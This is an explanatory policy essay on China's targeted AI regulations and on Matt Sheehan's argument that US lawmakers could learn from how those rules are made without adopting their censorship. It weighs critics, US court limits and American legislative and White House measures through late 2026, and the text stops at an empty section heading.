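# Should the United States Learn from China's AI Regulations? Matt Sheehan's Argument and Its Critics

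## How China regulates AI

China began issuing binding national rules on artificial intelligence in 2021, before any other country had detailed rules for the technology's everyday uses. They apply to companies that rank news feeds, generate images or offer chatbots to people in mainland China. Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who specialises in Chinese AI, argued in *Foreign Policy* in September 2023 that Americans could learn from how China makes its AI rules while rejecting their political content. Few critics have answered Sheehan by name, but a number reject the wider idea of China as a model. Some think the method depends on China's political system, others think the rules are inseparable from censorship, and others think the rules protect the public less than they appear to.

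Most of the rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The CAC is part government agency and part Communist Party body, and its main job is controlling what people publish and read online. According to Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, the CAC usually writes a draft, often with help from scholars at think tanks tied to other ministries, and then brings in other ministries to co-sign the final text, which gives them a stake in enforcing it.

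The result is targeted regulation, in which each rule covers one group of AI applications. The alternative is comprehensive regulation, in which a single law covers AI across all its uses. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example. The American debate centres on three of China's rules.

### Recommendation algorithms (2021)

The first rule grew out of a dispute over news. Toutiao, a ByteDance app, chose stories for each reader by algorithm, and by 2017 the Communist Party saw this as a threat to its power to decide which stories people see. The rule then grew to cover other grievances. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, traced one of them to a magazine article that went viral in 2020, which showed how the algorithms that set routes and delivery times were exploiting food couriers and putting them in danger. The public was furious, and within a year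 officials had added clauses on workers to the draft. Beijing was also cracking down on its large technology platforms in 2021, and officials added clauses on pricing and unfair competition.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft of the regulation on recommendation algorithms in August 2021. Four agencies signed the final version on 31 December, and it took effect on 1 March 2022. The regulation does not contain the term "artificial intelligence", but it applies to any company that uses algorithms to recommend, rank, filter or generate information for users in mainland China, or to assign them work.

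China's rules on recommendation algorithms include familiar consumer protections as well as controls on content. According to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a Stanford translation of the full text, companies must let users switch recommendations off and delete the tags that describe their interests. Platforms that dispatch work must protect workers' pay and rest. Sellers may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Companies must also "uphold mainstream value orientations", spread "positive energy", and set up manual intervention so that front pages and lists of trending searches display approved material. They may circulate news only from a range of outlets set by the state.

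The rule also created the algorithm registry, a government database that later rules repeatedly refer to. Developers must file details of any algorithm with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The text defines neither phrase, which gives officials considerable discretion over which algorithms to include.

### Deep synthesis (2022)

The second rule covers "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio or video. It began as a response to face-swapping videos, which caught the Chinese public's attention and made officials worry about deepfakes. The technology company Tencent had promoted "deep synthesis" as a more innocuous name than "deepfakes", and the rule's scope broadened along with the term. The CAC issued a draft in January 2022. Three agencies signed the final text on 25 November 2022, and it came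 into force on 10 January 2023.

The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) apply to companies that offer deep synthesis tools, the firms that supply the underlying technology, users, and app stores, which must check that providers have made the required filings for a product. Providers must put an unobtrusive technical mark on everything their users generate. If the output could mislead people, as with a cloned voice or a swapped face, they must also add a conspicuous label. Nobody may remove the mark or the label. A company that offers face or voice editing must prompt its users to get consent from the person whose face or voice is being edited.

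Providers must also verify users' real identities, for instance through a phone or identity card number. Services must "adhere to the correct political direction", and nobody may use them to make fake news or harm the nation's image. A provider that discovers false information must act to refute it and report it to the authorities.

### Generative AI (2023)

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the three agencies signed the deep synthesis rule. On paper, the rule already covered chatbots, since it lists question-and-answer dialogue among its technologies. CAC officials nonetheless thought it inadequate. The agencies had written it with deepfakes in mind, and labels are much less useful for a chatbot's text than for a forged video. The rule also applied only to services provided over the internet. On 11 April 2023, less than five months after finishing it, the CAC released a draft of a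 new rule that covered almost the same applications.

Sheehan calls this approach iterative regulation. The government issues a rule early and, when gaps appear, issues another that reuses the first one's tools. For example, the generative AI measures require companies to file with the existing registry and to label content as the deep synthesis rule specifies.

The April draft, which DigiChina translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), was strict, and Chinese scholars and companies argued over it in public for three months. Seven agencies issued the final version, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), on 10 July 2023, effective 15 August. The final version is much less strict than the draft.

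| | April draft | July version |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | In scope | Exempt unless the developer offers a service to the mainland public |
| Accuracy of output | Output "shall be true and accurate" | Providers take "effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers take "effective measures" to increase these qualities |
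| Forbidden output | Providers retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Providers correct the model, with no deadline |
| Security assessment | Every public service | Services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Users' real names | Compulsory | No such clause |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases where no other law sets a penalty | No fine of its own |

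The change to the accuracy duty mattered most to developers. Language models produce false statements, and no company knew how to prevent this entirely, so a literal reading of the April text could have kept every chatbot off the market. The removal of the real-name clause mattered less, because the deep synthesis rule already had one.

The political requirements hardly changed. Both versions invoke the core socialist values, the party's official list of national virtues, and both forbid content that incites subversion or separatism. Officials dropped a phrase about upsetting the "economic order or social order" and added one about harming the nation's image. Providers remain legally responsible as the producers of whatever their systems generate, so they have a strong reason to be cautious about what their chatbots might write.

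### From training data to public release

The measures require a company that wants to open a chatbot to the Chinese public to assess the system's security and file its algorithm. The thresholds for passing the assessment are in a separate technical standard. China's committee for cybersecurity standards published the first version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The current version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has been in force since 1 November 2025 and has the same thresholds for the tests described here. Some of the companies that must meet the standard helped draft it. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud worked on both versions, and DeepSeek joined them for the second.

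Before collecting training data from a source, such as a website, data vendor or open dataset, the company first samples the material. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company may not collect from that source. It samples the data again after collection and may not train on it if the sample exceeds the same limit.

Next it filters all the data and runs a second test to see how well the filtering worked. Staff pick at least 4,000 items at random for each type of data, such as text or images, and read or view them. At least 96% must be clean. Software then checks at least a tenth of the whole collection, at least 98% of which must be clean.

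The standard applies the 5% limit to each source and the 4,000-item check to the training data after filtering. Accounts of the standard sometimes treat the two tests as one. For example, *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a company that samples 4,000 items and blacklists the source if more than 5% fail.

The company then tests the model itself. It writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which it updates monthly and which must cover 31 risks. Eight fall under socialist core values, including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, such as by sex, age or region. Five are commercial, such as copyright infringement, and seven concern individual rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two, gross inaccuracy and uselessness, apply to sensitive services such as medical information.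 Staff put at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, describes this as a duty to give "correct" answers 90% of the time. An answer that an official would regard as harming the national image counts as incorrect even if it is true, while harmless factual mistakes from an ordinary chatbot do not count.

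A model could pass that test by refusing every awkward question, so another test measures refusals. Staff ask the model at least 300 questions that it should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They ask 300 more that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5%. The bank of questions it should answer must cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". The company therefore has to train its chatbot to discuss Chinese politics acceptably rather than refuse every political question.

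The 2024 document also told companies to watch for longer-term dangers: AI that deceives people, copies or modifies itself, or helps someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. None of these is among the 31 risks in the test.

The company can run all these tests itself or hire an outside assessor. If it runs them itself, the 2024 document requires the report to be signed by the company's legal representative and the people in charge of the safety assessment and the legal review. The company then submits the report to the regulator with its filing.

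For the registry, the company submits its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a security self-assessment. It also discloses which datasets it used for training. Officials have 30 working days to accept a complete filing and issue a number, which the company must display on its site or app. The public sees a shortened version of the filing. An app with several algorithms needs several filings, and Sheehan found companies that had made more than five for a single product.

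The recommendation rule lets a company file up to ten working days after launch, but a chatbot must go through registration and testing before launch. Sheehan reports that in the early days some companies waited several months for regulators to decide. Others looked at the requirements and moved into industrial uses of AI instead.

After release, the company must still monitor what users type and cut off those who repeatedly enter forbidden material. The 2024 document set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, but the 2025 standard lets each company choose and announce its own limit. Major updates to the model require a new assessment. It is less clear how strictly officials enforce these requirements, and the Georgetown University centre that translated the 2025 standard doubts that they can enforce its more stringent parts.

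### New rules since 2023, and a missing law

By June 2026 China had more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI, and the later ones cover a wider range of problems. The first big addition, *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), extended the labelling duty. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued it on 7 March 2025, and its first article cites the recommendation and deep synthesis rules as part of its legal basis. AI-generated text, images, audio and video must now carry one label that people can notice and another in the metadata, which is hidden information stored in the file.

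In late December 2025, the CAC published a draft rule on AI companions and other systems that "engage in emotional interaction with humans". A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) called it a significant expansion of regulation, well beyond the early focus on online content. It added that it was unclear whether the definition covered only companion apps or nearly every chatbot. Five agencies published the final rule on 10 April 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the authorities were concerned about emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users. The 2023 measures had offered only limited guidance on such services, according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, so the new rule again filled a gap in an earlier one.

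The rule took effect on 15 July 2026. The CAC's stated aims still include safeguarding national security, along with protecting citizens' rights, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). An article in Just Security, a US law and policy forum, argues that the United States can learn from the Chinese process and should treat emotional dependency as a risk for adults as well as children, ideally at the federal level. The article supports the wider idea of China as a model, but the rule it discusses did not exist when Sheehan wrote for *Foreign Policy*.

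In 2023 Sheehan wondered whether the CAC could keep its lead once regulation moved beyond online content. It has kept its lead on labelling and AI companions. China has not yet released the national AI law that he expected. In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would begin preparing a draft for the legislature that year. Sheehan thought China would probably release the law in the years ahead, as a comprehensive statute built on top of the targeted rules. In February 2024 he wrote that China was still debating whether to have such a law.

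As of December 2026, China has no comprehensive AI law comparable to the EU's AI Act, so Americans looking to it for lessons have its targeted rules to study instead. In July 2026, the state-run newspaper China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported an intention to speed up AI legislation. On 3 November, the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, promised faster work on a comprehensive law. The next day, the Chinese business outlet Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that the country had no unified national statute on AI.

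## Sheehan's lessons and whether American institutions could apply them

Sheehan's *Foreign Policy* essay came out on 12 September 2023, while Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader in the US Senate, was preparing a single law to cover AI as a whole. Sheehan thought China's targeted regulation had more to offer. His argument rests on four premises:

1. Americans can learn from the structure of a rule (how it works and how officials make it) without accepting its content (the values it enforces).
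2. Targeted rules suit a technology whose problems lawmakers do not yet understand well.
3. Each rule leaves behind tools and more skilled officials, which make the next rule easier to write.
4. Washington could work this way too.

### The case against one big law

Schumer announced his plan in April 2023, just after China released its draft rule on chatbots. Omaar (2023), in *Senator Schumer Should Maintain Resolve in the U.S. Approach to AI Regulation*, described the plan as a response to that draft. Schumer called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation" and said the United States could not let a rival "write the rules of the road". Sheehan quoted these remarks in the July 2023 Carnegie paper, two months before the essay, and complained that Americans kept using China's rules as a political prop without reading them. Others dismissed the rules as meaningless because Xi Jinping could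 ignore them at will.

Senate leaders rarely take such a direct part in writing a bill, as Fortune (2023) noted. Schumer believed that ordinary hearings would not produce the right policies and that AI would change before lawmakers had dealt with it, so he held private forums where senators could question executives such as Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. Republican senator Josh Hawley refused to attend one and called it a "giant cocktail party" for the industry, according to The Washington Times (2024).

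In the essay, Sheehan objected to the plan's scope. The law was supposed to deal with national security, jobs, misinformation, bias and democratic values, among other things. Sheehan praised the ambition but thought fitting answers to them all into one bill was "almost impossible". The problems were "just coming into focus", and the remedies might turn out to be "wildly different". China's own rules illustrate how remedies can differ, since a label that warns people about a forged video doesn't help a courier whose app sets an impossible delivery time.

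The Carnegie paper qualifies this in two ways. First, a targeted rule can still be broad. China's rule on recommendation algorithms covers both social media feeds and the waiting times that delivery apps calculate. Second, Sheehan expected China to write its comprehensive AI law last, as it had done with the internet. Ministries issued narrow internet rules through the 2000s and early 2010s, and the state then built its 2017 Cybersecurity Law on them. So Sheehan and Schumer disagreed more about when to write a comprehensive law than about whether to have one.

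Some Americans thought the country already had targeted regulation. Omaar, whose article predates Sheehan's essay, argued that a light-touch, targeted approach had long served the United States well and that Schumer's plan put it at risk. Brookings' *The US and its allies should engage with China* (2023) explains that under this approach, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau handles lenders' use of AI to grant credit, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) handles fraud, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission handles discrimination in hiring.

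But these agencies apply older laws to AI and mostly step in after something has gone wrong. The CAC writes new rules specifically for AI and requires companies to test a chatbot before the public can use it. Omaar and Sheehan both favour targeted regulation, but Sheehan's version would require the government to do far more.

### Tools that officials can use again

The algorithm registry is Sheehan's main example of a reusable tool. A ministry that wants information about a new kind of AI can add a clause to its rule requiring registration, instead of designing a new disclosure system. Sheehan called this "regulatory scaffolding" in the Carnegie paper.

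Sheehan also admitted that the information in the registry "may or may not prove to be useful" to regulators. This is a significant concession, because a form that is easy to reuse doesn't help if it collects the wrong information. At most, having a working registry lets officials correct the form without first having to build a registry.

When CAC staff first met AI companies to discuss their filings, they reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and the companies had to resort to metaphors and simplified language. Sheehan considered such meetings awkward but probably necessary. Regulators get to know the main companies and find gaps in their own knowledge, which they can then fill by training their staff or hiring better ones. The officials' inexperience also supports the case for starting with narrow rules, because new regulators will make mistakes, and a mistake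 in a rule about news feeds does less damage than one in a comprehensive law.

It is harder to show that the officials learned. The best sign is the July 2023 rule on chatbots, which dropped demands in the draft that no developer could have met. But Sheehan gave other reasons for the change in an interview for *How China's New AI Rules Could Affect U.S. Companies* (Henshall, 2023). The Chinese economy was weak, and participants in the public debate had concluded that the draft could stifle innovation. The CAC may have understood the technology better by July, or it may simply have given way to pressure.

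Sheehan also conceded that China's approach had drawbacks. When each rule partly overlaps with the last, companies struggle to work out what they must do, and Chinese regulators accept that confusion in order to keep up with the technology. China also had to go ahead without a model. Its policy analysts had hoped to follow the European debate and learn from the AI Act, but the Europeans were slow. Sheehan thought the United States could benefit from being further behind, because it could study everyone else's experiments.

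A month after Sheehan's essay, a Brookings commentary quoted with approval his line that America and its allies "can actually learn a lot" from China's approach. It recommended asking Chinese officials why they had chosen to license chatbots, exempt research and put a single agency in charge.

The choice of who runs the registry matters for Sheehan's argument. Because the CAC leads on all the main rules, the filings and the experience collect in one place. In the United States they would be spread across many agencies, and what an FTC lawyer learns about chatbots does not automatically reach the people who supervise lenders. If Americans copied the registry without deciding who would run it, they could miss much of its benefit.

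### Schuler's reply

The blogger Dave Schuler replied most directly to the essay in *The Cafeteria Approach*, a post on The Glittering Eye. The title is his name for picking attractive features from another country's policies while ignoring the rest of the country. His usual example is the American who wants Scandinavian social policy, and he thought Sheehan's essay combined this habit with naïveté. He was willing to believe that China's approach might work in China, but doubted that it would work in the United States, because Chinese society is more cohesive, China has no independent courts and the state controls access to the internet.

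Schuler also defended Schumer, arguing that a senator who expects "at most one bite from the apple" has good reason to put everything into one bill. If Congress tried a series of smaller rules instead, he predicted, they would be "blocked at every step by the courts", and the government would spend a fortune defending them and end up with very little.

The cafeteria objection is too broad as a general principle, because China itself borrows from abroad. Brookings points out that China's 2021 privacy law owes a great deal to the European Union's data protection rules, even though the two political systems have little in common. One of Schuler's readers commented that there is plenty of room between adopting another country's policies wholesale and learning from them, and that China might be most useful as a guide to what not to do. The objection therefore has to depend on specific differences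 between China and the United States.

The claim about cohesion is the weakest, given the public anger over couriers and the three-month fight over the chatbot draft. Sheehan also describes China's ministries as notoriously quarrelsome. In China, though, unlike in the United States, somebody can end the quarrels. *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn*, an Asia Society paper that largely shares Sheehan's view, makes Schuler's point better than he did, conceding that Beijing is "free from the burden of compromise" and can therefore regulate faster and more secretly.

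State control of the internet matters more for China's censorship than for its regulatory method. It helps Beijing keep unapproved chatbots from the public, but a government can require companies to file detailed reports without it. The United States already requires such reports before companies sell shares or new drugs.

The courts are a more serious problem, and Sheehan agrees with Schuler about the facts. A week after the essay appeared, he told Henshall that China was much more willing to issue a rule and work out the details later. Chinese companies lack what Sheehan called the "safety net of the courts and independent judges". They do not expect to win if they challenge the CAC in court, so they have to work with the agency or around it. This makes iterative regulation easy for Beijing. If a rule is badly written, companies lobby and officials adjust it. In the United States, a company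 can ask a judge to suspend the rule, and the case may take years.

Yet this is a poor argument for Schumer's plan, because opponents can sue over a comprehensive law too. A 2025 text on the New York State Senate website predicted "years of lawsuits" over a broad federal bill that would have overridden state AI laws, arguing that the Constitution reserves such powers to the states. A big law also gives opponents more provisions to challenge. If Congress passes several small laws instead, a court can strike down one and leave the others in force.

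Schuler's argument is strongest against rules that agencies make on their own initiative, the closest American equivalent to the CAC's rules. *"It's got everyone's attention"*, a 2023 article on Congress, reported that the head of the FTC had promised to help rein in AI, but that any new FTC rules would almost certainly face a legal challenge unless Congress gave the agency more authority. The Supreme Court made such rules harder to defend in 2024, when it ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. An American agency could not regulate news feeds, then chatbots, then AI companions, as the CAC did, unless its statute clearly covered all three. It would also have to publish each draft, take comments and explain its decision, and repeat the process to change the rule.

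Congress could avoid much of this if it managed to pass one law expressly allowing an agency to regulate AI application by application. Schumer's single attempt at legislation would then grant the power to make rules, and the agency could work out the rules as it learned. They would come more slowly than in China, and courts would still strike some down, but the method would resemble the one Sheehan describes.

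### What Washington did instead

The plan for a single law lasted less than a year. In January 2024 Todd Young, a Republican in Schumer's small negotiating group, said it was "fair to say" that the Senate would produce several AI bills rather than one. He said that other senators already had good proposals and that the ordinary committees would take over, The Washington Times reported. The Senate had moved towards narrower bills four months after Sheehan recommended them, though nothing in Young's explanation suggests that China influenced the change.

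In May 2024 the group published a 30-page roadmap that called for $32 billion a year in funding. Critics found it thin on regulation, according to Tech Brew's *Schumer seeks to forge a path for AI legislation* (2024), and no comprehensive law followed. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, blame the secrecy of the forums, to which they had objected in June 2023. Schuler had expected Schumer to get at most one chance to legislate, but he got none in that Congress, and his bill failed long before any judge could review it.

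Congress did pass a narrow law, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC enforces that duty. The House passed the act by 409 votes to 2. The vote gives some support to Sheehan's view that targeted laws are easier to write, but the act addressed a harm that almost nobody was willing to defend. Congress would find it much harder to agree on chatbots or workers' rights.

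States do most American lawmaking on AI, while the federal government has taken what Wu, in *Techno-Federalism*, calls a "limited, backseat role". California shows that a state can revisit a problem with a narrower law. Its governor vetoed a broad AI safety bill in 2024, then signed a lighter one in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

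Members of Congress have meanwhile tried to override state laws. A bipartisan House draft would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026) reported that September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that a Senate draft would also have overridden state laws, but in exchange would have imposed a federal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Either draft could have made rules more uniform across the country, but could also have ended some of the state experiments that Congress might learn from.

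The White House began to act in 2026, after the AI company Anthropic announced in April that it had built a model, Mythos, whose hacking abilities made it too dangerous to release to the public. Trump then issued an executive order that set up 30 days of government oversight before a model's release, but companies could choose whether to take part. In June, a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* described the order as a step towards regulation.

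The next step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed it on 29 September. They made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

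The accord had no dates, so the White House published some on 3 December (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board meeting to review its compliance. The companies have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish.

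The American measures come from Congress, the states and the White House, and they don't share tools the way the CAC's rules share a registry and labels. The Take It Down Act, for example, created a system for removing images, but that system is no use for the White House's measures on model safety.

The White House has come closest to iterative regulation by moving from voluntary testing to voluntary commitments, and then to deadlines for those commitments. The administration was also considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But the December list includes no filing to a government agency, so companies and their auditors will gain most of the experience, whereas Sheehan's argument depends on officials gaining it.

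Because these measures are voluntary, companies have little reason to sue over them, so Schuler's prediction about the courts has also hardly been tested at the federal level. The main obstacle so far has been Congress, where lawmakers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Two months later, Democratic senator John Hickenlooper wrote in a letter that the Senate was still "acting too slowly" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

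Schumer may now get a second chance. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer for the Senate leadership with a plan for AI. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reported that Van Hollen wanted to pass enforceable safeguards first and develop a long-term framework afterwards, which is close to the order Sheehan described in China. Schumer is nonetheless the incoming majority leader. According to *Schumer Lays Out Senate Democrats' 2027 Agenda* (Rainey, 2026), he has put AI regulation at the top of the bills that need longer negotiation and plans to introduce them later in 2027. Trump will still be president then and could veto whatever Congress passes.

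## Whether the regulatory tools can be separated from censorship

Sheehan's first premise is that how a rule works can be separated from what it demands. In the July 2023 Carnegie paper, he listed the tools that China's rules had created: disclosure requirements, ways of auditing models, and technical performance standards. He wrote that other countries could use them for purposes ranging from "authoritarian controls on speech to democratic oversight of automated decisionmaking".

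Sheehan claims only that the regulatory tools can be separated from censorship. Sheehan agrees that information control is a central goal of all three of China's main rules, and wrote in June 2026 that Washington "shouldn't just imitate Beijing's approach". To refute the claim, critics therefore have to show that the tools would lead to censorship in the United States, not only that China's rules serve it.

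### Democratic provisions in an authoritarian rule

Two months before the Carnegie paper, Sheehan's colleague O'Shaughnessy (2023) examined the April 2023 draft of the chatbot rule in *What a Chinese Regulation Proposal Reveals About AI and Democratic Values* and found provisions "straight off the wish list" of people who want AI to support democracy. The draft banned discrimination, made developers legally liable and restricted user profiling. People could complain to a company if its chatbot's output infringed their privacy or used their likeness. Yet the draft also required output to reflect the core socialist values. It applied only to companies and did not mention the government's own use of AI.

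O'Shaughnessy concluded that principles such as fairness, privacy and transparency can protect an authoritarian state as easily as a democracy. The Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights contained similar principles, but American agencies would probably apply them differently because they answer to different institutions. The Chinese draft was only 2,300 characters long and did not define "discriminatory" or "true and accurate", which left officials to decide what they meant.

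*Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* reached a similar view of the two earlier rules, calling many of their provisions "not inherently authoritarian" but warning that officials can use the vague ones to punish companies selectively. It also points to a double standard, since the rule on recommendation algorithms bans companies from using algorithms to register fake accounts while the Chinese government uses bots to bury news of protests. A ban on fake accounts would be reasonable in almost any country, but it protects the public less if the state ignores it.

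These findings support Sheehan's premise but make it less useful. Americans could copy a clause about discrimination or privacy without copying Chinese censorship, but they would still have to supply the definitions and oversight. O'Shaughnessy wanted lawmakers to let the public see how regulators use their discretion, give watchdogs more money, and regulate the government's own AI.

### Labels, filings and tests

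The label on synthetic media is the easiest tool to separate from censorship. Even without the clause about the "correct political direction", viewers can learn from a label that software made or altered a video. Labelling requires no judgment of the video's message and leaves officials fairly little to interpret. The political danger comes from a different clause in the deep synthesis rule, the duty to refute false information. According to *Picking the Rose*, the party's idea of a rumour includes accounts of past events that contradict the official version. An American law could require the label without that duty.

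American courts would probably let lawmakers require a company to label the output of its commercial image generator, but lawmakers would struggle to make a satirist label a video of a candidate. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has let governments require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell, and "made with AI" fits that description reasonably well. Political speech has much stronger protection. California restricted deceptive AI content about elections and allowed parodies only if they carried a label. A federal judge struck the law down, writing that "California cannot pre-emptively sterilize political content" (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama 2025, *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*).

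The algorithm registry would need more changes. The duty to register depends on an algorithm's influence over the public, which is a political criterion. Americans would need to replace it with another, such as whether a company uses the algorithm to decide who gets a job or a loan. Much of the registration form could stay the same, because its questions about training data and safety assessments have nothing to do with party doctrine.

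Chinese officials decide which algorithms must register, and they can keep a chatbot off the market by not accepting its filing. An American registry could give officials much less power if companies only had to notify the government. American courts would scrutinize a registry that worked as a licence much more closely, because they presume that requiring official permission before publication is unconstitutional.

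The legal risk would also depend on what the form asked. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. The judges thought the law probably forced the companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A question about which datasets a company used is easier to defend, but even requirements to disclose facts have opponents. In December 2025 the White House told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing AI developers to disclose information.

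The test of a chatbot's answers is much harder to separate from censorship. Americans could not simply delete the risks listed under socialist core values, because they include terrorism and pornography. If they did, the largest remaining group would be discrimination risks, which many Americans also consider political. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from the Georgetown centre that translated the standard, describes algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as risks that are widely recognised internationally. That recognition doesn't determine what the US government may require a chatbot to say about them.

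Without its list of risks, the Chinese test is a procedure in which the developer writes a bank of questions, puts a sample to the model and sets a pass mark. An American developer could use this procedure voluntarily, and could even use the Chinese check for excessive refusals to find out whether its chatbot was too evasive. But if the government required the test, somebody would have to decide which answers were acceptable, and this would give officials more discretion than requiring a label or a factual form would.

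The First Amendment would probably rule out a compulsory test of political answers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court warned against letting a government change private speech to achieve "its own conception of speech nirvana". Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as speech. Even so, a law that prescribed a chatbot's answers about American history would invite challenges from the company that offers it and from its users.

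A 2025 US executive order on "woke AI" requires the models that federal agencies buy to follow principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama note that the order applies only to government purchases and is easy to comply with. The CAC has far greater power because it decides what the public can use. But China's rule on training data also calls for truth and objectivity, and in both countries the effect depends on who interprets those terms.

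Tests of dangerous capabilities avoid much of this problem because whether a model can break into a computer network does not depend on anyone's politics. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already works with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing for security risks, and Sheehan wants the government to expand this kind of work. The line is less clear when testers have to judge text, such as instructions for making a weapon, but they are still assessing whether the instructions would work, not whether the government approves of an opinion.

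The voluntary tests in Trump's June 2026 executive order are of this kind. The order imposed no licensing or preclearance, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The White House denied overseeing AI models, saying that oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", as King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* reports. The United States therefore has a form of pre-release testing without the censorship, but, unlike in China, companies have no legal duty to take part.

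### Learning from China without legitimising it

The October 2023 Brookings commentary went further than Sheehan's essay by discussing what Americans might learn from particular Chinese decisions. One was the decision to license chatbots. Licensing usually favours large companies that can afford the paperwork, but by then the CAC had approved two established companies and three startups. The commentary suggested that China might have found a way to license AI while preserving competition, although five approvals are weak evidence for that.

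According to the commentary, exempting research spares developers a long wait for permission but may leave the CAC unable to check before release whether they are working safely. The commentary also raised the question of why China had not chosen a narrower rule for training data, one that would require accurate data only when the law requires accurate output.

Liability is the best example for Sheehan's premise that the regulatory tools can be separated from censorship. China holds the company that offers a chatbot to the public responsible for illegal output, rather than the developer of the underlying model or the user. Americans were still debating whether chatbots fall under Section 230, the law that shields online companies from liability for what their users post. The United States could copy China's choice of who is responsible while keeping its own, much shorter list of illegal material,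 such as fraud and defamation. Chinese companies delete too much partly because China's list is so long and vague. A shorter list would reduce that problem, though cautious companies might still block some lawful speech.

The commentary also shows a weakness in separating structure from content. It suggests that the CAC chose licensing partly because it uses licensing to control information, and that China may have put one agency in charge because it wanted central control of online content. Americans can still use a tool that censors designed, but they shouldn't assume that Chinese officials chose it because it was the best way to make AI safe.

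The commentary warned that public engagement with Chinese regulators "risks normalizing and legitimizing this draconian speech policy". It said the risk might be greatest with the CAC, because its decisions may reflect the party's priorities, and recommended also meeting other institutions, including the Ministry of Science and Technology and Tsinghua University. It still supported engagement, because China already had rules in force while Western governments were "still thinking about it", and because Chinese officials knew the most about how the rules worked and could explain the reasons for them.

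This objection applies much more to meetings than to Sheehan's limited claim. A congressional aide who reads a translation of China's testing standard does not improve the CAC's reputation. But many of the questions in the commentary are about why officials made their choices, and reading alone would not answer them. Americans who want those answers have to accept some risk of legitimising the people who give them.

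In 2026, critics of official talks argued that Beijing would use engagement as "performative cover" for its complaints about American export controls, according to a contributor to ChinaFile. The contributor conceded that they might be right. Foreign Ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation at the only round of AI talks, in Geneva in 2024. But the contributor also thought China had since become more attentive to AI's dangers. This dispute is about diplomacy, and Americans can study Chinese rules whether or not the two governments are talking.

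### Free speech and the Colorado lawsuit

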